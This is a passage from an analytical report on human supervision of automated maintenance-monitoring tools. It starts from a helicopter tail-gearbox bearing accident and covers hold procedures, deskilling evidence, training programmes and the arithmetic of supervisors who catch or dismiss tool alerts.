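CHC added the missing step to its procedure, required the monitoring system to be working before flight, and had a second licensed engineer make an extra check before release. This check helps only if that engineer opens the data independently. Two licensed engineers had looked at G-WNSR's graph together and reached the same wrong conclusion.

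In January 2017 Sikorsky told operators to review the gearbox index every three flying hours if they used the older software, or every six if they used an updated version of the newer software. Any single reading above 1.75 now required an inspection of the bearing. Sikorsky also restored the 1.75 limit for the newer software, but until the next release the program still displayed 2.5 and would not have produced an alert for a reading of 2. Until then, safety again depended on someone remembering the lower limit. In March Sikorsky advised technicians to zoom in routinely on the latest data. According to HeliHub, the industry safety body HeliOffshore later published guidance that made the newer software the main tool for monitoring this bearing.

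Better review on the ground cannot prevent a failure if the fault develops and the part fails between downloads. CHC allowed at most five flying hours between downloads, while British rules permitted 25, but this bearing failed about four flying hours after the first high reading. If that reading had come just after a download, the bearing could have failed before anyone reviewed the data. The AAIB therefore made two recommendations to EASA.

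The AAIB first asked for research into taking readings more often, because the system sampled each sensor only about 2% of the time in cruising flight. EASA agreed in 2020 but changed its position in December 2025. It now says modern systems can complete a cycle of readings within minutes, and that the main obstacle is the need for steady flight to get valid data. In its January 2026 update, the AAIB lists this recommendation as closed and EASA's response as adequate.

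The other recommendation was for software to analyse the data in near real time and for crews to learn of any high reading, at least before take-off and after landing. EASA changed its guidance in December 2024 but left cockpit indications optional. It argued that requiring them was "not justified and potentially counterproductive", partly because a false warning in flight could lead a crew to make a dangerous landing. The AAIB replied that it had deliberately limited the recommendation to helicopters on the ground. It rated the response "Not Adequate" and closed the recommendation because EASA plans no further action.

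The AAIB's argument is stronger when the helicopter is already on a deck. G-WNSR stood on the Elgin platform for 22 minutes after nine high readings in a row, and a message then would have given the crew a strong reason to stay. However, a false warning could strand a helicopter and its passengers on a platform with no engineers.

### A procedure for doubtful results

CHC had specialists available at all hours, and its engineers were supposed to contact them if the software raised an alert. The gearbox tool raised none, so the procedure did not require Engineer A to call. HeliOffshore's guidance for operators, *Health and Usage Monitoring Systems* (Alamond, Garrington and colleagues, 2020), sets a stricter rule for red alerts. The aircraft may not fly again until the operator's specialist has given an acceptable answer, unless the manufacturer's approved instructions specify otherwise. That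 is a good rule, but it also depends on an alert, and it could have stopped G-WNSR only if the engineer's doubt had been enough to trigger it.

A procedure that does so needs four steps.

1. Any result that the reviewer cannot explain blocks release. This includes missing data, a graph that will not enlarge and a scale that looks wrong. The reviewer doesn't have to show that a fault exists.
2. The reviewer writes the doubt down immediately, as an open item that the certifying engineer must clear before signing. The AAIB mentions sticky notes and phone reminders, which help memory but do not prevent a signature. An entry might read: "Tail gearbox graph: limit line very low, zoom not working. Condition of bearings unknown. Hold for vibration specialist."
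3. A named specialist answers before anyone uses the equipment. The specialist should open the original data, because a screenshot would reproduce the display fault. If no answer arrives within the agreed time, the question goes to a deputy or the manufacturer, and the hold stays in place.
4. The open item goes into every handover, even when all the other work is finished. The engineer also tells the people planning the next flight, so that they can look for another aircraft.

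A certifier can find an open item but not a dismissed alert. Alamond and colleagues also recommend keeping a signed record of every data review and having a second person or team check open defects and support requests every day. If an aircraft flies at dawn, that check has to happen overnight.

The decision to lift the hold must be based on evidence about the part in doubt. Oil samples are useful for checking many gearbox bearings, but they would have been a poor test on G-WNSR because the bearing in doubt was sealed in its own grease, separate from the gearbox oil. Samples from October had shown raised copper and silver, but the AAIB found them inconclusive. Removing the bearing and turning it by hand would have been more informative.

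A successful second attempt also does not explain why the first one failed. The pilots at Elgin had a doubt too, and they settled it by lifting off again and finding that the pedals worked. The damaged bearing was probably behaving inconsistently. Under the same procedure, they would have shut down and called an engineer, because they were only guessing that the wind had caused the problem.

### What a hold costs

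Asking the question about G-WNSR would have caused almost no disruption. More than seven and a half hours passed between the release and the morning flight, and a specialist with the data could probably have read off the peak in minutes.

Inspecting the bearing would have taken longer. Sikorsky later estimated that removing, inspecting and refitting the assembly would take 11 hours of labour, or about eight hours from start to finish if mechanics did the tasks one after another. Preparing the helicopter and returning it to flight would take more time. If the mechanics had started early in the evening, they might have finished before the morning flight, but starting at 11:45 pm would have delayed it. An engineer with a doubt should therefore call at once rather than wait until the end of the shift.

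Most holds will turn out to have been unnecessary. After the accident, operators reported completing the inspection Sikorsky had ordered on 253 S-92As, and they sent back 19 shafts with their bearings. Eighteen showed no unusual wear, and none was in a condition close to that of G-WNSR's. At 11 hours each, the inspections would have taken nearly 2,800 hours of labour. The whole fleet was checked, so these figures do not show how often an engineer's doubt is justified, but they suggest how much work operators will accept to rule out such a failure.

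The helicopter time lost to a standing procedure depends mainly on how often results are doubtful. Suppose a base with 15 helicopters reviews 30 downloads a day and one review in 200 gives a doubtful result, which means about one hold a week. If each doubt takes an hour to answer and one in five also needs an eight-hour inspection, the base loses about 2.6 helicopter-hours a week, many of them at night. If one review in 20 gives a doubtful result, the base loses about 27 hours a week and has a hold on most days. Engineers would then be tempted to settle doubts among themselves, as the two in Aberdeen did.

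An operator can reduce the burden by applying the full procedure only where a failure could kill someone. A puzzling reading from a cabin fan, for example, can be logged while the aircraft keeps flying. For critical parts, CAA guidance already treats up to one alert leading to maintenance in every 50 flight hours as a reasonable target. For a helicopter on a busy schedule of ten flight hours a day, that is one such alert every five days.

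An engineer who grounds a helicopter also comes under pressure, and may have nothing to show the customer except a strange-looking graph. Alamond and colleagues warn against any real or perceived pressure to finish an investigation before the next scheduled flight, and suggest telling flight operations early that the aircraft may be unavailable. An engineer should also be able to place a hold without a manager's permission, and the manager responsible for punctuality should not be able to lift it.

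The AAIB found a calm and well-organised hangar in Aberdeen, so pressure does not seem to explain what happened there. Encouraging staff to speak up would have done little to help an engineer who intended to raise a doubt but forgot. Such encouragement matters more in a busier workshop, where an engineer who remembers the doubt may decide that raising it isn't worth the trouble.

Managers can make that less likely by how they treat a hold that proves needless. HeliOffshore's list of 16 measures for monitoring systems includes false alarms, support requests and deferred defects, according to HeliHub (2017). If needless holds become common, those figures should help the operator find and repair the sensor or screen causing them, without asking engineers to be less cautious.

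## How jobs change and which skills staff need

Engineers can question a graph only if they know what a normal one looks like. Maintenance staff used to learn this by diagnosing machines themselves, but software now does part of that work. In *Human Factors for Maintainers in a Digital World*, published in the trade magazine AVM, the human-factors consultant Phillip Jasper says the technician's role is shifting from solving problems to interpreting probabilities. He adds that technicians now have to switch between mechanical work and screens, which can interrupt both. His account is expert opinion, and most research on how maintenance jobs have changed also reports opinions.

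### What experts told interviewers

Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology wanted to know why maintenance staff often reject advice from predictive software. They reviewed research on work psychology, forecasting and maintenance, and drew from it ten propositions about how people, tasks and organisations affect acceptance. They then discussed the propositions with six experts from industry and academia. The interviews led them to four factors that help staff adopt a tool, as Badings reports in *Paper in the International Journal of Production Research* (2022):

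- Trust between the decision-maker and the model or its maker. A planner who can ring the developer and ask why a pump scored badly is more likely to use the score.
- Control over the decision. The planner can move a proposed repair from Tuesday to Friday.
- Enough mental capacity. Someone already handling three breakdowns has little attention left for a forecast.
- Proper allocation of decisions within the organisation. If the technician receives the advice but only the planner can book the work, one of them needs a different role.

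Six experts can show that these factors are plausible but not how much each one matters. The study was also about acceptance, so a technician who accepted every recommendation, right or wrong, would count as a success. *Behavioral Maintenance Management* (Van Oudenhoven, 2025) describes further interviews with maintenance decision-makers at two companies. It also describes experiments that vary how much control people have and how the software words its advice, and experiments like these can measure decision quality. PrimaVera, the research project behind the work, acknowledges that its framework for studying maintenance jobs captures subjective experience and cannot objectively assess the technology or the maintenance procedures.

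Golightly, Kefalidou and Sharples (2017), in *A cross-sector analysis of human and organisational factors*, interviewed 13 of the 20 specialists they approached. Most worked on monitoring for railways, factories, nuclear power, vehicles or roads, and one came from financial services. The interviewees stressed that organisations using the tools need technical competence, and that keeping the tools running after installation takes money and staff. The interviews were about supplying such systems, so they are better evidence of what suppliers think customers lack than of how technicians' work has changed.

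### What aircraft maintainers say about trust

Miller, Holley and colleagues (2026) surveyed maintenance staff online between June 2025 and February 2026 for *Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance*. Of the 102 people who completed the survey, about a third were managers, slightly more were technicians and the rest had other roles. In the table, the middle answer is "neutral" for the first three questions and "somewhat" for the others.

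| | Positive | Middle | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI to assist with maintenance tasks | 37% | 42% | 21% |
| Would trust AI to decide without my intervention | 29% | 34% | 36% |
| Would trust an AI decision as much as a human one | 23% | 34% | 43% |
| Confident that AI makes accurate, timely decisions | 21% | 52% | 28% |
| Confident that AI is safe and reliable | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Important to be able to override AI and stay involved | 89% | 7% | 4% |

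Miller and colleagues overstate these answers. They write that 72% believe AI can make accurate and timely decisions, but most of those people were only "somewhat" confident. They also say that 70% do not trust AI to make decisions, but that figure includes everyone who answered "neutral". The clearest result is that respondents want to be able to overrule the software. Many are undecided about trust, which is reasonable when the question covers everything from engine monitoring to work scheduling.

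Even with a random sample, 102 answers would leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Miller and colleagues treat weak trust as a problem the industry should fix, but more trust improves safety only if the tools are reliable. It would be more useful to know whether technicians trust accurate tools more than inaccurate ones.

The survey measured attitudes but did not observe people at work. People can express caution and still rely heavily on software, as the trainees in Bertović's inspection experiment did when they accepted about half of the planted errors.

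### Five skills for supervising a tool

A team can practise each of the following skills on ordinary jobs.

- Diagnosing without the tool: A ventilation fan's motor cuts out twice in a morning while the monitoring software is down. The technician measures the current, turns the fan by hand to feel for a tight bearing, and chooses a test that would separate an electrical fault from a mechanical one.
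- Reading probabilities and trends: A tool gives each of ten pumps a 5% chance of failing this month. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is about 40%, so the planner keeps a spare ready. A technician should also notice that a temperature that rose by 1°C, then 2°C, then 4°C in successive weeks may reach its limit sooner than a straight line would suggest.
- Knowing what the sensors and training data cannot show: A vibration sensor on a pump bearing may not reveal a crack in the outlet pipe. A model trained on pumps that run at constant speed may misjudge one that has just received a variable-speed drive. The technician names these gaps before accepting a healthy score.
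- Documenting disagreement: The tool diagnoses a misaligned shaft, but the mechanic suspects a loose foundation bolt. A useful entry reads: "Tool: misalignment, 88%. Disagree. Alignment measured, within limits. Vibration halved after tightening bolt 3." The next engineer can check this, and the tool's developers can learn from it.
- Resisting schedule pressure: A duty manager rings at 6 am to ask whether a train with an unexplained brake warning can leave at 6:30. The technician explains what is unknown, which test will settle it and how long the test will take, and refuses to guess in the meantime.

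Jasper also recommends an agreed procedure for escalating conflicts between the software and an expert, because training alone won't make people disagree with a tool or delay a train.

### Why automation can remove the practice it depends on

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why diagnosing without the tool may be the hardest of these skills to keep. She wrote about industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, where conventional automation runs the process and a person takes over when it fails. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people the rest, including unexpected failures.

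Taking over from an automated system requires skills that people lose when they don't use them. An operator who once adjusted a plant smoothly may start to overcorrect after months of watching a screen. If the plant then behaves oddly, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault or their own clumsy adjustment. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice.

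Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice. Bainbridge warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills from years of manual work, and that later generations won't have those skills. She called pure monitoring "very boring but very responsible", and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

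For example, a technician who reviews 100 diagnoses a year would see ten wrong ones if the tool is right 90% of the time, but only one if it is right 99% of the time. The more accurate tool therefore gives the technician much less practice at recognising errors. Asking the technician to write down the health score every shift would not help much because, as Bainbridge pointed out, people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

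Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to maintenance. A technician diagnosing a pump usually has hours rather than seconds, so precise timing matters less than in a control room. Mechanics also keep handling machines after software takes over the analysis. Their diagnostic skill is more at risk than their hands-on skill, especially if they only carry out repairs the software has chosen. Bainbridge drew on studies of operators and on general psychology, and did not measure how much skill people lost after a particular system was introduced. Her argument gives good reason to expect skills to fade, but employers can't use it to estimate how fast.

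### What colonoscopy studies measured

Some of the most relevant measurements come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches live video of the bowel for small growths, much as an inspector searches borescope video for cracks. Doctors look especially for adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Machine-learning models can mark suspicious places on the screen.

The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study's 1,443 procedures were too few for a precise estimate, and the fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

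The fall may have had other causes, because the researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI. Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) point out that the patients differed between the periods and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking. They add that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. These results weaken the case for skill loss but don't refute it, since a study of this size could easily miss a change in the rarer advanced growths.

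A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
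|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The small changes among the experienced doctors were not statistically significant. But that group's results are also compatible with a fall of about five points after the AI was removed, so the two studies conflict less than they first appear to. AI did not improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' results either. They may have relied on it very little, and so had little reason to lose skill.

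Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore disappear once people work unaided again. A maintenance team would usually be closer to the Polish situation, using the tool on most days and working without it only when it fails.

### Whether comparable maintenance data exist

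Nobody seems to have published comparable measurements of skill loss among maintenance staff. In *Human Factors in Non Destructive Testing*, Bertović (2025) lists skill degradation among the challenges of using AI for inspection, but the summary of her talk contains no measurements. In the truck study, researchers estimated that technicians judged breakdown risk better with a tool, but did not test them after taking it away.

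Experiments on other tasks give mixed results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading. AI help improved performance at first, but people performed worse and gave up more readily once they lost it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several studies of this kind, including one by Karny and colleagues in which people benefited from AI and showed no later loss. A brief effect on a mathematics test is also quite different from an engineer gradually losing expertise built over 20 years.

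This evidence can justify modest spending on practice, since an unnoticed loss of skill could be dangerous in critical work. But an operator can't use the Polish figure to predict that its own inspectors will find a fifth fewer cracks.

### How novices learn when the tool gives the answer

Experienced technicians who rely on AI can lose diagnostic skills that apprentices who rely on it may never acquire. With a good tool, an apprentice in their first month could replace the right valve without knowing why it failed. The supervisor would see a correct repair and might assume that the apprentice could diagnose the next failure without the tool.

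Automation can also remove the easy cases that people learn on. Suppose a workshop deals with 200 faults a year and the software correctly diagnoses 160 of them, mostly the straightforward ones. Apprentices who diagnose only the remaining 40 would start with faults that are nearly all difficult, which they used to reach only after practising on easier ones.

The less experienced Norwegian doctors show how a tool can help without producing lasting improvement. Their detection rate rose by almost eight percentage points with AI. When they stopped using it, the rate was no longer significantly different from its starting level after adjustment for differences between patients. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in that last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest gain or loss. About 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and some improvement from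 ordinary experience would not have been surprising. It is unclear whether the tool held these doctors back, because the trial had no comparison group of trainees who never used AI. Each doctor had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies, so they were not complete beginners.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result among real beginners. Three doctors trained with AI and three without it, each completing at least 500 supervised procedures. In their first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts taught the AI-trained doctors to look more carefully. The rates are fairly precise because they come from 6,000 patients, but the study compared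 only six doctors, and those trained with AI may have been better from the start.

*Brainrot* (2026) summarises a study by Shen and Tamkin that found the opposite among programmers. Of 52 novices, those with access to an AI assistant understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors in it, especially if they used the assistant passively. Access to the assistant also did not save a significant amount of time.

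The type of help may explain part of the difference. Colonoscopy software marks a place on the screen and the trainee still has to decide what it is, whereas a programming assistant can supply the finished answer. Nobody has tested this explanation in a maintenance workshop, but it suggests that a box around a suspected crack would harm an apprentice's learning less than a message reading "replace valve 3".

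A supervisor could ask apprentices to write their own diagnosis first, reserve some easy faults for them to solve unaided, and have them explain what evidence would prove the tool wrong. The tool could also give a hint before the answer. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that assistants restricted in this way have prevented losses in learning, but have not yet produced better results than learning without AI. Apprentices should not clear alerts on critical parts until they have shown that they can diagnose past cases on their own.

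### Four ways to keep skills in use

Nobody appears to have compared the main remedies directly in maintenance, so an employer has to judge them by indirect evidence and cost.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Regular work without the tool | Bainbridge's reasoning, with indirect support from medicine | Slower work, and missed faults if nobody checks the tool afterwards |
| First judgement before seeing the output | Indirect, from puzzles and medical image reading | Perhaps ten minutes a case |
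| Simulated faults | Bainbridge's reasoning and earlier research on fault-finding | High for a realistic simulator, low for replayed recordings |
| Inspection practice with feedback | One very small experiment with inspectors | Staff time and a library of known flaws |

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. An airline could similarly have inspectors read one engine video in ten without the software's marks, then run the software before releasing the engine. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, also describes restoring the lost practice as the most straightforward remedy, at least in principle. But an inspector who misses a crack learns nothing unless someone points it out, so working without the software is most useful when a later check reveals the inspector's errors.

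Asking technicians to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's adds little work, because they have to examine the case anyway. The experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gave people logic puzzles with a simulated AI assistant, then took the assistant away. Those who had done more of their own reasoning while the assistant was available tended to do better afterwards. This is a correlation, and people who prefer to think for themselves may differ in other ways. The experiment also varied the cost of asking for help, and people asked more often when the cost was lower. A required box for the technician's own diagnosis could therefore be a useful small obstacle to relying on the AI, provided that staff don't just type "unclear" to get past it.

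Simulated faults are the only practical way to rehearse failures that a team may never have seen. According to Bainbridge, a simple simulator can teach how a process normally behaves, but fast reactions require a realistic one. A static picture of a vibration graph is poor training for spotting faults that appear as changes over time. A team could instead replay eight weeks of gearbox readings in ten minutes. Exercises should also include software failures, since the three-day monitoring course in the G-WNSR case had not taught engineers what different mouse movements did to the graph. No simulator can cover faults that nobody has imagined, so staff also need general methods, such as checking a strange reading against an independent measurement.

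Practice with feedback has the most direct evidence, though very little. Virkkunen, Haapalainen and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Feedback and Variation on Inspection Reliability*, tested it during a week-long course for ultrasonic inspectors. They recorded the signals of three real cracks in a welded steel tube, then used software to place altered copies in clean scans. Inspectors searched 150 images in each round. Some saw their hits, misses and false alarms after every image, while others practised without this feedback.

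The researchers began with nine inspectors and excluded one who had marked so many false flaws that the result was meaningless. Of the four who received feedback, three improved clearly. The fourth found more small cracks but still missed some large ones. All four completed three or four full rounds, compared with one or two in the other group, so extra practice may explain some of the improvement. The results also don't show how long the benefit lasted. The method is still attractive because inspectors get so little feedback in ordinary work, and copying signals is much cheaper than making new cracked parts.

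If an employer can make only one change, the best choice is probably to ask staff for a first judgement and then give them feedback on the confirmed cause. This takes little time and uses the team's own machines. Realistic simulators make more sense where staff must respond within minutes or a rare mistake could kill someone.

### A one-year programme for six technicians

A power station could start with the following programme for six technicians who supervise a pump-monitoring tool. The hours are planning estimates.

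| When | Activity | Hours per person |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Diagnose 20 past cases without the tool | 2 |
| Month 1 | Spend a day on the tool's sensors, known misses and probability figures | 8 |
| Weekly from month 2 | Assess one pump before opening the tool's result | 8 |
| Monthly, months 2 to 11 | Work through ten recorded cases, with the answer after each | 10 |
| Quarterly | Spend half a day on a simulated fault | 16 |
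| Month 12 | Diagnose 20 new cases without the tool | 2 |

That comes to 46 hours each, less than 3% of a normal working year. Preparing 140 cases at half an hour each adds 70 hours, for a total of about 346. A station without enough confirmed faults could borrow cases from the manufacturer or another plant, or add artificial faults to data from healthy pumps. Many of the cases should show pumps without faults, or technicians will learn to find a fault every time.

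The weekly pump should sometimes have no alert, so that staff practise finding faults the tool has missed. In the quarterly exercise, the tool could give a wrong diagnosis while a colleague playing the shift manager presses for a restart. The technicians would have to find the fault, record their disagreement and keep the pump out of use. Everyone should know it is an exercise. Bainbridge advised against artificially increasing the number of computer failures in live work, because operators would stop trusting the system.

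If money is short, the station could cut the half-day exercises from four to one, which would save 12 hours per person. Apprentices should have extra monthly cases, starting with easy faults. Managers should use the scores to choose training rather than to set pay, because tying pay to scores would give staff a reason to get help with the answers.

The first and last tests need cases of similar difficulty. A technician who scores 14 out of 20 at the start and 12 at the end may have been unlucky. For the whole team, with 120 answers in each test, a change of less than about 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance. If the team's score falls by more than that, the station should increase unassisted practice before it hands more of the diagnosis to software.

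## Testing whether supervision improves the result

To find out whether technicians improve on the AI tool they supervise, a power station has to compare three results on the same kind of cases: the technicians alone, the tool alone, and both together. Testing only the technicians, even every year, is not enough. Suppose technicians working alone miss 20% of faults, the tool alone misses 10%, and technicians using the tool miss 11.5%. A manager who compares only the technicians' results before and after the tool arrived will see misses fall by more than 40% and call the project a success, even though the technicians using the tool miss more faults than the tool does alone.

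The unaided result is still useful because it shows whether the tool is worth paying for and how well the station would perform if the tool stopped working.

### Factory workers and radiologists checking a tool

An experiment at a Siemens electronics factory shows why the tool's own result matters. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked factory workers to judge 200 product images each, with advice from a learned model. Some workers saw only a quality score from 0 to 100. Others also saw a heatmap of where the model suspected a defect. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective products rejected and the share of sound products approved.

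| | Tool alone | Workers with score | Workers with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defects detected | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Tool's errors corrected | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Tool's correct outputs overturned | – | 6.5% | 1.4% |

Workers who saw only the score corrected most of the tool's errors and still did worse than the tool, because they also overturned 6.5% of its correct outputs. The heatmap probably helped because it showed workers where to look, unlike the sensor weights, which made no clear difference in the Toronto experiment.

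In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. Those who saw only the tool's score found 90.4% of the lesions, compared with 71.4% for the tool, but their balanced accuracy was lower, at 79.1% against 82.2%. These figures imply that they correctly cleared about 68% of the healthy images, compared with 93% for the tool. Whether the radiologists made the result worse depends on how much a missed lesion matters compared with a needless follow-up. Heatmaps raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy to 83.8%, but those who saw them corrected slightly fewer of the tool's errors (51%) than those who saw only the score (58%).

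Neither experiment had a group working without the tool. The factory workers and the people in the road-image experiment could judge only from pictures.

### What the wider research has found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the combination did better than either alone where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54).

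The average loss does not appear in every group of studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. The comparison also tends to overstate the loss slightly, because whichever side scored higher in a small experiment may have been lucky.

In October, the same researchers published an update on generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and again found that people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage.

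The update excluded rule-based aids and simple predictive models, which make up much of the software that raises maintenance alerts. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to what would happen in any one hangar. Human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with letting software scan the data while a technician checks the sensor and the machine.

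In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people make a good tool's results worse because they want to contribute something, underestimate how accurate the software is, and trust human judgement more. The article cites a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey, which examined the problem in highly reliable decision support. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) describes a similar problem with alarms. Operators often rely on them too little, so the operator and alarm together tell real problems from harmless ones less well than the alarm alone.

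Supervision may not improve the result even when staff know how reliable the tool is. *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality* reports an experiment in which participants were told that a tool was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, or were told nothing about its reliability. Only those told "100%" followed it systematically. The others made worse decisions than the tool would have made alone. An employer can't honestly promise 100%, and technicians who believed it would have no reason to look for faults the tool had missed.

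Averages also hide differences between people. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants matched faces with help from a recognition system. On average they did worse than the system, but 46.3% equalled or beat it. Some of these people were probably lucky, so an employer should test people more than once before deciding who supervises what.

Another approach is to send a person only the cases in which the tool is unsure. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this with a small language model, GPT-5-mini, and people recruited online. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. When people saw the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least certain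 about, they improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions and did not improve significantly where the model was wrong. Engineers know far more about pumps than these participants knew about their questions, but a plant should still check that its tool is less confident when it is wrong before using confidence to decide which cases people review.

### When a supervisor adds more misses than they catch

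The earlier formula for human review also works when only missed faults count. If m is the share of faults the tool misses, c the share of those misses the supervisor catches, and d the share of correct alerts the supervisor dismisses, the share that both together miss is

m(1 − c) + (1 − m)d

If a tool misses 10% of faults, and its supervisor catches 30% of those misses but dismisses 5% of correct alerts, together they miss 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 11.5%, of faults. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 faults in this case and in four variations, each with one change.

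| | Missed by the tool | Caught by the supervisor | Correct alerts dismissed | Missed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original arrangement | 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| Supervisor catches 50% of misses | 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Supervisor dismisses 2% of correct alerts | 100 | 30 | 18 | 88 |
| Tool misses 20% | 200 | 60 | 40 | 180 |
| Tool misses 5% | 50 | 15 | 48 | 83 |

To reduce the total number of missed faults, the supervisor must catch more than 45% of the faults this tool misses or dismiss fewer than 3.3% of its correct alerts. Each additional percentage point of correct alerts dismissed cancels the benefit of catching nine more percentage points of the tool's misses, because the tool flags nine faults for every one it misses. This is another reason to require new evidence before anyone clears an alert.

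The supervisor improves the result with the weaker tool but worsens it with the better one, so an operator should repeat the comparison after upgrading its software, even if the staff and the procedure are the same.

These counts leave out the false alarms that the supervisor removes. The low-threshold tool in the earlier example also missed 10% of faults, and it raised about 200 false alarms for every 10 faults, or about 20,000 for every 1,000. If the supervisor dismisses 80% of those 20,000, the workshop avoids about 16,000 needless jobs.

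Whether that justifies 45 wrongly dismissed faults depends on what the airline would otherwise do about each alert. At the earlier prices of $100 for an inspection, $3,000 for a repair and $60,000 for a failure, if the airline would otherwise inspect every flagged part, the dismissals save about $1.6 million in inspections but cost about $2.6 million in failures, so it would do better to inspect them all. If it would otherwise replace every flagged part without inspecting it, the dismissals save about $48 million and cost $2.7 million.

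Needless work can also be dangerous. AIN (2026) reports that Daniele Scarpazza and Joseph Hutter found higher rates of accidents and serious incidents caused by the aircraft itself in light aeroplanes that had recently undergone inspection and maintenance. They searched US records from 2008 to 2024. AOPA, the American aircraft owners' association, says these included 20,524 events involving small piston aeroplanes. The result may not apply to airlines, whose staff and checks are different. But if one needless job in 1,000 introduced a serious fault, avoiding 16,000 needless jobs would prevent 16 serious faults, about as many as the 15 extra misses in the example.

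### Why ordinary records mislead

An operator's maintenance records are a poor source for these numbers because the decisions being tested also determine what the operator can observe.

If a mechanic replaces a bearing after an alert, nobody learns whether it would have failed. The operator may count the job as a prevented breakdown even if the bearing would have lasted another two years. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) explains that past maintenance policy biases the data, and that the ideal remedy would be to assign different levels of maintenance to similar machines at random, which is hard in practice. An airline could do this for cabin fans by replacing a random half of those with borderline scores and watching the rest. For gearbox bearings, where it could not run such a trial, the best evidence usually comes from cutting open the part after removal.

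Early replacement also distorts estimates of how long parts last. Suppose a plant installs ten pumps. Three fail, at four, six and eight months, and the plant replaces the other seven at 12 months while they are still running. The average age at failure is six months, but most of the pumps lasted at least twice that long. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) warns that counting only completed lifetimes makes parts look shorter-lived than they are, and can lead a plant to replace them too often. It uses the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies the shares of running parts that survived each failure date. In this example, that gives 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8, or a 70% chance of lasting 12 months.

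The method works for these pumps because they were removed on scheduled dates. When an alert triggers the replacement instead, the removed parts are the ones that looked most likely to fail, so treating them like any other part still running makes the fleet look more reliable than it is.

A finding of "no fault found" is also ambiguous, because the alert may still have been right. Pelham (2020), in *What are the safety implications of no fault found?*, defines it as a reported fault for which the maintainer's check finds no cause, and cites an estimate that such events cost airlines $200,000 a year per aircraft. Aviation Today's *Avoiding NFF* (2005) links many of them to intermittent failures in electronics. A cracked solder joint, for example, might open in the cold and vibration of flight and close again on a warm workbench. Suppose mechanics confirm 40 of 100 alerts and find nothing in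 the other 60. If 12 of those 60 were intermittent faults, 52 of the alerts were right. The operator should record the 60 as unconfirmed and track the units by serial number, because a unit that returns with the same complaint probably has a real fault.

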